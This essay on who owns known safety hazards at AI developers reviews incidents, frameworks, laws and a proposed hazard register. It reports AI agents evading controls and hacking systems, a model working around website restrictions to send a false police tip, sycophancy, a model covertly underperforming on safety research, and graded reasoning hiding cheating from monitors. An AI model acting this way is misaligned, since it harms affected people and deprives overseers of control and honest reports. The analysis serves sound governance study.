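Some of OpenAI's evidence supports both explanations. After the incident, the company found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The models' tendencies were therefore dangerous, but OpenAI could have greatly reduced the danger. It chose to run the test without those safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. But removing safeguards from a test makes it more important that someone is responsible for stopping the test.

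Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the May signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". OpenAI's report shows that responders investigated the alert and reached the wrong conclusion, rather than knowingly dismissing it. The paper's main point is still sound. The agents' misbehaviour does not explain the decision to restart on 7 July, just as the weak switch that made GM's cars stall does not explain why GM left them on the road for years.

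### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision to launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so the people deciding had to weigh the testers' vague impression against the good results. They launched the update, which OpenAI later said was the wrong call.

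The launch was a failure of judgement rather than of ownership. Somebody with the authority to delay the update heard that something might be wrong and approved it anyway. It was also partly a failure of detection, since the testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy.

The missing test is a better example of an unowned hazard. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet no launch test covered it. Building a test would have been an obvious first step for anyone responsible for that risk, and the testers would then have had a measurement to support their unease.

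After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. This gives testers' impressions more weight, but someone still has to decide how much unease justifies blocking a launch.

### Accidentally graded reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. This check becomes less reliable if developers also grade the reasoning during training, because a model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave out the plan rather than to stop cheating. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training.

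Until somebody noticed the fault, this was a failure of detection, though someone could have been responsible for checking what the training process rewarded.

Once OpenAI knew, it had to deal with the grading and decide how far to trust the written reasoning of the models it had already trained. The grading is fairly easy to assign because it belongs to the people who run the training. The question of trust is much easier to leave without an owner, because correcting the training process does not answer it and it affects every team that relies on reading the reasoning. That question became more important after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI made monitoring models' written reasoning a central part of its response.

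### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

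Anthropic called the effects minimal, and the police site had marked the tip as spam. But the police said taking two months to detect and report it was "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 coverage.

The two months may include two failures. Until somebody at Anthropic noticed the tip, the problem was detection. Any delay after that would be a failure to act, and the four questions would apply to whoever was responsible for telling the police. A company can tell which failure was worse by separately recording when an action happened, when somebody noticed it and when the company told the people affected.

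Anthropic also had a reason to look for such cases. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. By then the general danger of letting models under test use the live internet was known, even if this particular tip was not. Someone at Anthropic who owned that wider hazard could have immediately ordered a search of old test records.

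When Anthropic published its findings, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a strong interim safeguard because it does not depend on anyone spotting the next bad action in time. It also makes some tests less realistic, so people will want to lift it, and somebody will have to decide when that is safe.

### A model that quietly did worse safety work

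*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a problem that the company could not yet explain. Staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the first group and about 16 percent in the second, and it did not say that it was holding back.

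An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. With GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

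OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but staff noticed the problem, tested it and published the result. That is very different from the late May sighting of the message board. The finding belongs with hazards that have no known fix. Its owner can limit which tasks the model does, keep looking for the cause and decide what evidence would justify lifting the limits.

The finding also complicates the repair of other hazards. AI developers increasingly use their own models for safety research, so the owner of a known problem may give part of the repair to a model that does it badly without disclosing it. The owner could then believe the repair was finished, and probably only someone who tested it independently would find out otherwise.

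## What do AI companies' own rules and the law say about who owns a risk?

Most leading AI companies publish rules for deciding whether to release a new model, but few name anyone who must manage a risk once someone finds it. California and the European Union largely let the companies decide who that should be. A voluntary European code calls for executives who own the risks, but assigns them whole areas of work rather than individual findings.

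### How twelve companies scored

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, or policies for identifying, assessing and reducing the most severe risks from their models, and twelve companies did so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

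A framework that never mentioned a criterion scored 0 percent on it. Sparse details earned 25 percent, a structured approach with important gaps 50 percent, and a thorough one with minor gaps 75 percent. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". These results bear most directly on ownership:

| What the framework should set out | Best score | Overall picture |
|---|---|---|
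| Who owns the risks | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%, xAI 25%; nine of the twelve at 25% or below |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight at 0%, so the median is 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Median 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0%, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA |
| How to decide whether a model goes ahead | Six companies, 75% | Ten of the twelve at 50% or above |

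The companies did best on the last row, probably because somebody has to approve a model before it launches, just as an FAA manager has to sign before a planned change. A finding that arrives between launches doesn't require anyone to make a decision, so whether anyone acts on it depends much more on its having an owner.

Even Microsoft's score of 75 percent doesn't mean that each finding has an owner. Microsoft earned it by delegating authority over risks to designated senior executives, who could be in charge of hundreds of findings and never look at most of them. NVIDIA comes closer to having a register, with a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that it maps to assets. Mapping those hazards to people as well would be a fairly small step.

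Anthropic's risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves certain training and release decisions and makes sure the Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer owns the risks or advises and challenges the people who do. If the officer does both, Anthropic needs someone else to act as verifier.

The study measures what companies publish, not what they do. A company with a named owner for every risk in its register would score 0 percent if its framework didn't mention those owners. A company can also promise more than it delivers. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing. A written process can also earn a good score without working well.

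Scoring also took judgement, and the researchers' own organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Even so, the low scores on ownership are more reliable than the exact ranking, because it is easier to see that a framework names no risk owner than to choose between a score of 25 and 50 percent.

The companies have good examples to copy in one another's frameworks. A company that adopted the best governance provision from each of the twelve would score 75 percent on governance, while the median score was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors are mature ideas that AI companies have not adopted, whereas methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet.

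### Who decides at the leading developers

OpenAI has published a new framework and new training rules since the study, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The table gives OpenAI's arrangements for releasing and for training models, and the Anthropic policy that the study scored:

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releasing a model | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | "OpenAI Leadership" | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision |
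| OpenAI, training a model | The training team, whose case a colleague challenges in writing | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Internal oversight bodies such as the same committee |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Internal teams, with some outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, with reports also going to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body |

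Google DeepMind's framework gives little detail about who owns a risk. Stelling and colleagues gave it 12 percent for governance, partly because it refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them or their members. It also scored 10 percent or less on escalation, so it would give an employee with a single worrying finding little guidance on where to report it.

#### OpenAI's two frameworks

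OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, sets out its release procedure. The procedure sensibly separates advice, decision and oversight. But it leaves the decision to "leadership" rather than to one person, and Stelling and colleagues point to a clause that lets leadership decide without the advisory group taking part.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older policy "remains the foundation".

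In the new framework's section on allocating responsibility for risk management, OpenAI names two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, is responsible for complying with the European code. The section contains no job titles. The next page lists some, such as the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness, but only for people who may propose changes to the framework. The framework therefore doesn't identify who must manage a particular risk, such as a cyberattack.

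OpenAI says the framework is a public summary of a fuller one it keeps for European purposes, so the unpublished version may name people. Job titles can also go out of date quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, the Head of Preparedness lost a team within about two months of the title appearing in the framework.

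OpenAI's framework is better on risk acceptance. Before releasing a model, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, which gives a later reader grounds to reopen the decision. But OpenAI does not identify who signs the justification or who watches for those changes. Every six months, it checks whether to update the report on its most capable models, which is the closest thing to an end date for the acceptance. OpenAI can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the old one.

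OpenAI's framework addresses individual problems mainly in its rules on incidents. Employees can escalate a possible incident, and OpenAI then judges its severity and notifies "appropriate internal teams". After the investigation, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to deal with open action items. This follow-up is therefore optional, and the framework sets no deadline for it and assigns nobody to do it. A separate incident response plan contains the detailed procedures and may assign people.

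OpenAI published the framework on 28 May, around the time one of its teams first saw the agents' message board. The team could in principle have reported the board as an incident, though the framework covers models used only inside the company in just some cases.

#### OpenAI's training guidelines

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded a forthcoming model might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

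The next month, OpenAI issued guidelines for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a full safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence.

卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's safety review of training runs should work. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. The senior leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers this in their performance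 reviews.

These rules come closer than any others OpenAI has published to giving a particular hazard an owner. A training run is much narrower than a category such as cyber offence, and it is obvious who should deal with a fault in it. The vetoes make a dangerous run easier to stop, but a reviewer who holds one has no duty to deal with the problems the review finds.

Under the guidelines, if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should also immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training runs. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

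The second rule is weaker than it looks, because people can acknowledge an alert without dealing with it, as some clinicians in the Houston study did. It also would not have stopped the June 2026 test, since responders did look into that alert.

Problems can also spread from one training run to another. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. The leader of the first run would then know whom to warn. The guidelines as reported leave open who decides what happens to the other models, which may belong to different teams.

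Tying leaders' performance reviews to incidents could backfire. It gives them a good reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to argue that a borderline case was not an incident. OpenAI's guidelines partly guard against this by requiring records of agents' activity that nobody can alter and by giving auditors enough access to test the safety case.

OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

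#### Anthropic's reporting channel

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clearer route for a single concern, because staff knew which person would receive their report. They could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about a possible breach of the policy, and Anthropic promised a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

The channel was for reporting breaches, but a hazard can be serious without breaking any rule, as the helicopter traffic near Washington showed. An Anthropic employee who found a dangerous behaviour that the policy did not mention would have had no breach to report.

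Version 3 replaced it in February 2026 and removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, unlike some other companies that weakened their frameworks. A risk's owner may still find it harder to argue for stopping work after the company has withdrawn its promise to do so.

### Binding law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and what internal governance puts the framework into practice. The law does not require them to name a risk owner. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

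This fine may make companies keep the promises they publish, but it also gives them a reason to be vague and could discourage them from publishing the most useful promises. If a company publishes a rule that a named executive must decide on every serious finding within 30 days, a decision that takes 31 days breaks the rule. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise that mentions only "internal governance practices."

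SB 53 does require large developers to follow up on individual concerns. They must give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. They must also update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and show the reports and responses to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Nobody had a binding duty to keep answering the engineers at General Motors or the controllers in Washington. But the law still doesn't require one person to decide what happens to the danger, so a company could report every month for a year that the matter was under review.

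New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. All of these duties fall on the developer as a company. Prosecutors and regulators can therefore hold the company to account, but the duties don't settle who inside it has to act.

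The EU's AI Act likewise puts its duties on the provider of a model. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and must track and report serious incidents.

### Voluntary codes and standards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed text on risk ownership. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code's eighth commitment, on allocating responsibility, separates "systemic risk ownership" from oversight, from support and monitoring, and from assurance.

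Under the Code, owning the risks includes managing the response to serious incidents. A developer can meet the commitment by giving ownership to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product. Those executives then pass parts of it down to the managers of particular research areas or products. An executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors them.

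This arrangement avoids two of the problems at the oil and gas company that Monteiro and colleagues studied. The owner controls the work that needs to change, and the person who challenges the owner has no production target. Signatories also commit to giving those responsible enough staff, budget and computing power. But the Code divides ownership by area of work, so a finding that crosses two research areas could still have no owner unless the executive above both managers notices it.

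OpenAI's public framework reflects only part of this. It identifies the Irish board as the oversight body but names no executive as an owner.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organizations document roles and responsibilities for AI risks and that executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. This last recommendation is specific enough that it could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the company could not stop all its models at once.

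ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Senior management must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles, and designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk. When something fails to meet the standard's requirements, the organization must correct it, consider the cause and check that the correction worked. The standard assigns this duty to the organization as a whole.

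ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, is firmer and requires a company to identify the owners of its security risks and have them approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among its security controls, so it should already have named risk owners for that part of its work. Adapting this procedure, which its security staff know, to cover model behaviour would probably be easier than inventing a new one.

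### Findings that do not match a category

An executive responsible for a category of risk can act only on findings that someone assigns to it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has four categories: cyber offence, biological, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.

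Many known model issues fall well short of being systemic risks. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files without asking has a fault that its developer should fix, but the fault is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify. It encouraged some users to act on impulse, but OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation concerns strategic efforts such as influence operations and election interference. A company could appoint an owner for each of the four categories and still leave both problems without one.

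Other findings fit two categories. The agents' message board showed models evading their developer's controls, which OpenAI counts as loss of control. The same agents were breaking into computer systems, which looks like cyber offence. If each category had an owner, each owner could reasonably have expected the other to deal with the problem.

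## How should an AI developer assign a known issue or safety finding?

An AI developer should give every recorded hazard an owner within an hour. The first owner can be whoever is on duty, but within days the hazard should move to the person who can order and pay for the fix. If two teams each decline it, it should pass automatically to their shared manager at a fixed time.

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a tester at an AI developer, runs a coding model through 2,000 long tasks and finds that it deleted files without asking in eight of them, or 0.4 percent. Customers run 50,000 such tasks a day, so she estimates 200 deletions a day. Because her estimate is based on only eight cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 390. Some of the deleted files will be temporary files that nobody needs, but others will be someone's only copy.

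Other industries already use parts of the procedure, and the rest is a proposal:

| Step | Time limit | Established or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the report in one register | At once | Established in nuclear plants and US military programmes |
| Give it a default owner | One hour | Software companies keep staff on call for urgent faults; doing this for every safety finding is a proposal |
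| Transfer it to the right owner | Two working days if it is already doing harm, otherwise two weeks | Proposal |
| Escalate it if teams decline | At the transfer deadline | The FAA escalates disputes that meet set criteria; escalation by the clock is a proposal |
| Decide what to do | One week after the transfer | Established, but the time limit is a proposal |
| Have a verifier check the result | Before closure | Established, though many software projects skip it |

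The time limits are judgements, so a developer should adjust them after a few months of use.

### Put every report in one register

Reports of the same hazard can arrive by different routes. OpenAI learns of possible safety incidents from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, public reporting forms, regulators and the press. Companies that sign the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to look through police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the firms that build on their models how to report a serious incident.

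Some users report a problem without meaning to. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how reasoning models can find unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. For example, a customer who types "where has my folder gone?" may have revealed a deletion that no test had caught.

All these reports should go into one register so that somebody can connect them. Ruth's test, 31 support tickets and an angry post on social media might each look minor to the team that received it. Nobody connected the warnings about helicopters near Washington's airport.

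Security and safety staff may prefer separate registers, but these would be risky because a hazard such as the OpenAI agents' message board belongs in both. Separate specialists do make sense. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the software company Red Hat, recommends parallel structures for security and safety within one risk management programme, because the two need different skills. It also points to an apparent lack of ownership processes for AI models. In a shared register, a developer can hide the technical details of a security flaw from most staff and still let them see who owns it and when a decision is due.

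The register should also accept findings that nobody has measured. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's own account of the flattering version of GPT-4o, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests overrule its testers' impressions. "This version feels slightly off" describes a hazard poorly, but it is enough for an owner to order a better test. The entry can leave the rate blank. Similarly, the Code requires companies reporting serious incidents to state which facts they do not yet have.

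Recording a finding need not slow researchers down much, though some may object to the paperwork. Ruth's first entry needs only what happened, how often, how to reproduce it and who saw it. If that takes ten minutes and the company records 40 findings a week, the writing takes less than seven hours a week across all its staff. Faults that could not hurt anyone can stay in a team's ordinary bug tracker. It is more disruptive when a finding interrupts somebody's other work, but a developer cannot avoid that without leaving the hazard unaddressed.

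### Name a default owner within an hour

Ruth records the deletions at 9:40 on Monday morning. Colin, the safety manager on duty, becomes the hazard's owner at 10:40 unless someone better placed to handle it has already taken it.

Colin's job is to check that the report is real, limit the harm and find the right owner. To limit the harm, he needs the power to switch on an interim safeguard or pause a feature without asking permission. If he could only advise, it might be unclear who could stop the harm, as with OpenAI's alert of June 2026.

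Colin cannot retrain the model, so he changes the software around it to move deleted files into a folder where customers can recover them for 30 days. The change is running by 12:30. It does not catch files the model deletes through a script it has written, but it makes most deletions reversible while the company decides what to do.

The person who finds an issue should not own it by default. If Ruth had to fix every issue she found, she would have a reason to find fewer. She also has no control over the product or the training.

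Colin still owns the hazard after his shift ends at six. He keeps it until another named person, such as the next duty manager, accepts it in writing. A hazard passed "to the night shift" has no owner until somebody on that shift takes it on.

### Choose someone who can order the fix

To find the right owner, Colin asks which decision would fix the problem. It could be a decision about training, the product or the launch. He then asks who can make that decision and has the budget to carry it out.

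The deletions involve three teams:

| Candidate | Could order | Could not order |
|---|---|---|
| Howard, head of training for coding models | Retraining, in about six weeks | Any change to the product in the meantime |
| Marta, head of the coding product | A confirmation step within a week, or withdrawal of the product today | Retraining |
| The policy team | A rule on when the model may delete files | Either change |

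Marta is the best choice because she can stop the harm even if the retraining never happens. Howard may be closer to the cause, but he can do nothing for customers for six weeks. He should still have a dated task in the entry, because customers who see a confirmation box fifty times a day will start clicking "yes" without reading it. The policy team should write the rule that Marta and Howard both need, perhaps that the model may delete files it created and must ask about any others.

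Marta and Howard should not own the hazard jointly. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, would make the managers of individual AI products or research projects responsible for the risks of those projects and products, with an executive above them. He advises against splitting responsibility between executives because doing so can dilute it. He is discussing whole areas of work, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a single finding, where there is less to divide.

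Besides money, the budget has to give Marta the records of Ruth's eight failed tasks and engineers for the confirmation step, and give Howard computing time for the retraining.

Sometimes nobody at Marta's level can limit the harm alone, for instance when a safe fix requires the training and product teams to make changes on the same day. In those cases, the manager both teams share should own the hazard. This should remain the exception, because handling every finding that crosses two teams this way would soon overload senior managers with small decisions.

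Colin has two working days to complete the transfer, because the hazard is already doing harm. A shorter limit would probably produce worse choices.

### When two teams each decline

Marta declines to own the hazard because the model learned the behaviour in training, and Howard declines because the product team gave the model permission to delete files. Both have a point, and they could argue for weeks.

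Under the procedure, anyone who declines ownership has to name a better owner and give a reason. Marta and Howard have named each other, so the entry now shows what they disagree about. Colin still owns the hazard, and the recoverable folder stays on.

At 9:40 on Wednesday the two days run out, and the register automatically passes the dispute to Joan, the vice president they both report to. Colin does not have to decide whether it is serious enough to bother her, or worry about annoying two department heads. He also cannot hold it back as "too political", as a manager near Washington did with the request for fewer landings.

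Joan has until the end of the day to choose an owner. If she doesn't, she becomes the owner, which gives her a reason to answer. She picks Marta at 11:00. By then the argument has lasted about a day, and roughly 200 more deletions have happened in that time.

A deadline can make Joan choose hastily, and she may pick the wrong person. That is usually less harmful than waiting, because Marta can still propose a transfer later and the hazard has an owner in the meantime.

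Joan could consult a risk committee, but a committee may not be able to carry out its own decision. Stelling and colleagues describe the committee at G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, whose members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs research or products. The committee could advise Joan well on the deletions, but it would probably need someone like her to act on that advice.

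### The register entry before and after

Ruth's first note is typical of what a busy person writes. By Thursday the entry contains what somebody new to the problem would need to take a decision:

| Field | Monday, 9:40 a.m. | Thursday, 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "Coding model sometimes deletes files" | Deletes files without asking in 0.4% of long tasks, about 200 times a day |
| Evidence | "See test run" | 8 of 2,000 test tasks; 31 support tickets |
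| Finder | Evaluation team | Ruth, evaluation team |
| Owner | "Coding" | Marta, head of the coding product, since Wednesday, 11 a.m. |
| Owner's powers | Blank | Can change or withdraw the product and spend eight weeks of engineers' time |
| Interim safeguard | Blank | Recoverable folder since Monday, 12:30 p.m.; misses deletions by scripts |
| Decision due | "ASAP" | Next Wednesday, 11 a.m. |
| Tasks | "Training are aware" | Retraining: Howard, six weeks. Rule on deletions: Alice in policy, Friday |
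| Verifier | Blank | Neil, risk team |
| If the date passes | Blank | Goes to Joan |

On Monday, nobody on the coding or training team has agreed to do anything, although a reader of the entry could conclude that the coding team owns the problem and the training team is helping. Marta has powers because naming her would achieve little without them. If eight weeks of engineers' time proves too little, she can ask Joan for more, and Joan's answer will appear in the register.

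Marta must choose by next Wednesday whether to fix the fault, accept the risk for a stated time, or put off part of the work. The last option needs its own rules. She cannot leave the entry open without deciding.

### Keep the finder, owner and verifier apart

Ruth found the hazard, Marta owns it, and Neil will check the fix. Marta should not check it herself, because she wants the product back to normal and may be too quick to conclude that the fix worked. Ruth can give Neil her test, but he should add others. Howard's team will have trained the model on the cases Ruth found, so it could pass those and still delete files in unfamiliar ones.

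Neil also needs his own computing budget, because ruling out a rare fault takes many tests, and a verifier who has to ask the owner for computing time will probably run fewer. If a model still deleted files in 0.4 percent of long tasks, Neil would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no deletions in 250 tasks. He needs about 750 tasks without a deletion to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen below 0.4 percent, and about 7,500 for 0.04 percent.

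Independent checks matter even more if the owner uses an AI model for part of the repair, because OpenAI found that one of its models did worse safety work without disclosing it.

These roles fit the three lines of defence model, which banks, airlines and many other companies use. Schuett explains how AI companies could adopt it. The first line is the managers who run research and products, and they own the risks. The second line, which includes risk and legal staff, helps them and challenges what they do. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Marta is in the first line and Neil is in the second. Ruth could work anywhere in the company, or outside it.

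Colin fits less neatly, because he belongs to the second line but owned a first-line hazard for two days. That seems acceptable for a short period, since he has no sales target to protect and leaving the hazard without an owner until the first line settled its argument would have been worse.

Choosing verifiers is harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would arguably not give them second-line duties. But the people who know how to test a coding model for stray deletions may well work in a technical safety team. The developer could borrow one of them for a single check and require them in writing to report the result to Neil.

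The three lines model is popular, but nobody has shown that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no good studies of whether it works, and some of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had similar arrangements on paper.

 Schuett counts such failures as only weak evidence against the model, because the companies may have applied it badly.

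Critics also complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The procedure reduces that danger by giving the decision to Marta alone. Neil can refuse to close the entry, but he cannot choose the fix. Critics add that second-line staff may see only what the first line shows them, so Neil should test the model himself rather than rely on Marta's summary.

For the most serious hazards, the verifier could come from outside the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Four outside groups could not check every fix at a large developer, so most verifiers will have to be employees.

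Internal auditors would check whether hazards like this one get owners on time, and would not normally retest the deletions either. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of decision rights and escalation to cost less than audits of models and to stay valid longer, because companies change their structures less often than their models.

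### Would the owner become a scapegoat?

People will avoid owning hazards if they expect to be blamed for them. Marta did not train the model, and she may have joined the company last month. It would be unfair to blame her for the deletions just because her name is in the register.

Owning a hazard means having to make the next decision about it. Marta would be at fault if she let Wednesday pass without deciding or hid what she knew, but not merely because a customer lost a file after she had made a reasonable choice with the facts she had.

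Under the principle of "just culture", European aviation law protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for owners of safety findings. The Code offers part of this protection by listing non-retaliation against people who report information about systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but that protects finders more than owners.

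The register can protect owners too. If Marta asks for three weeks of Howard's time and Joan refuses, the entry should record that Joan made that decision and accepted the extra risk. After an accident, a company under public pressure may still look for somebody to dismiss, whatever its policy. Marta will be in a stronger position if she can show what she asked for beforehand.

A deeper objection comes from safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, who argue that accidents in complex systems result from many interacting decisions, so investigators who look for one responsible person miss most of the causes. The deletions could easily have had four causes: training that rewarded finished tasks, a product that gave the model broad permissions, tests that did not count deleted files, and a hurried launch.

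They are right about causes, so somebody other than Marta should lead the investigation. Otherwise it may not extend beyond her product. But even when a hazard has four causes, someone still has to decide by Wednesday whether the product stays on sale. If a missing test turns out to be at fault, it becomes a separate finding with its own owner.

A small team can share the work on a finding as long as the register names one member who has to answer when a date passes. Four people who talk every morning will usually notice that nobody has fixed something, so they may reasonably say they don't need this process, and they may resent having to pretend that the problem belongs to one of them. But being small is not enough by itself, since groups of three in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment failed to produce a volunteer more often than the large groups did.

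### A finding with no known cause

A developer can't assign a finding to whoever controls its cause if the cause is unknown. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. When OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent.

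The increase in mentions of goblins did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later. The reward that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit had also spread to answers that did not use the personality, which made the source harder to identify.

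In November, any of several training teams might have been responsible. It would have been easier to assign the finding by its effect, to whoever ran the product where the goblins appeared. That owner could have borrowed an investigator and set a threshold for looking again, such as another doubling. OpenAI had little reason to do this for a verbal habit, but it would have had a very good reason if the habit had been deleting files, which could spread from one part of training to another in the same way.

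When investigators find the cause, the owner can transfer the hazard to whoever controls that cause. Until then, an unknown cause is a reason to keep investigating and to maintain the interim safeguard.

### An issue that the next model inherits

OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. The training data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

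A developer should hand over open issues when it starts training a new model, rather than at launch. The new model's owner would receive the old model's list of issues and have to test for each one during training. The old model's owner would stay responsible for each issue until the new owner accepted it. This proposal would not have shown OpenAI where the goblins came from, but it might have led someone to search the training data sooner.

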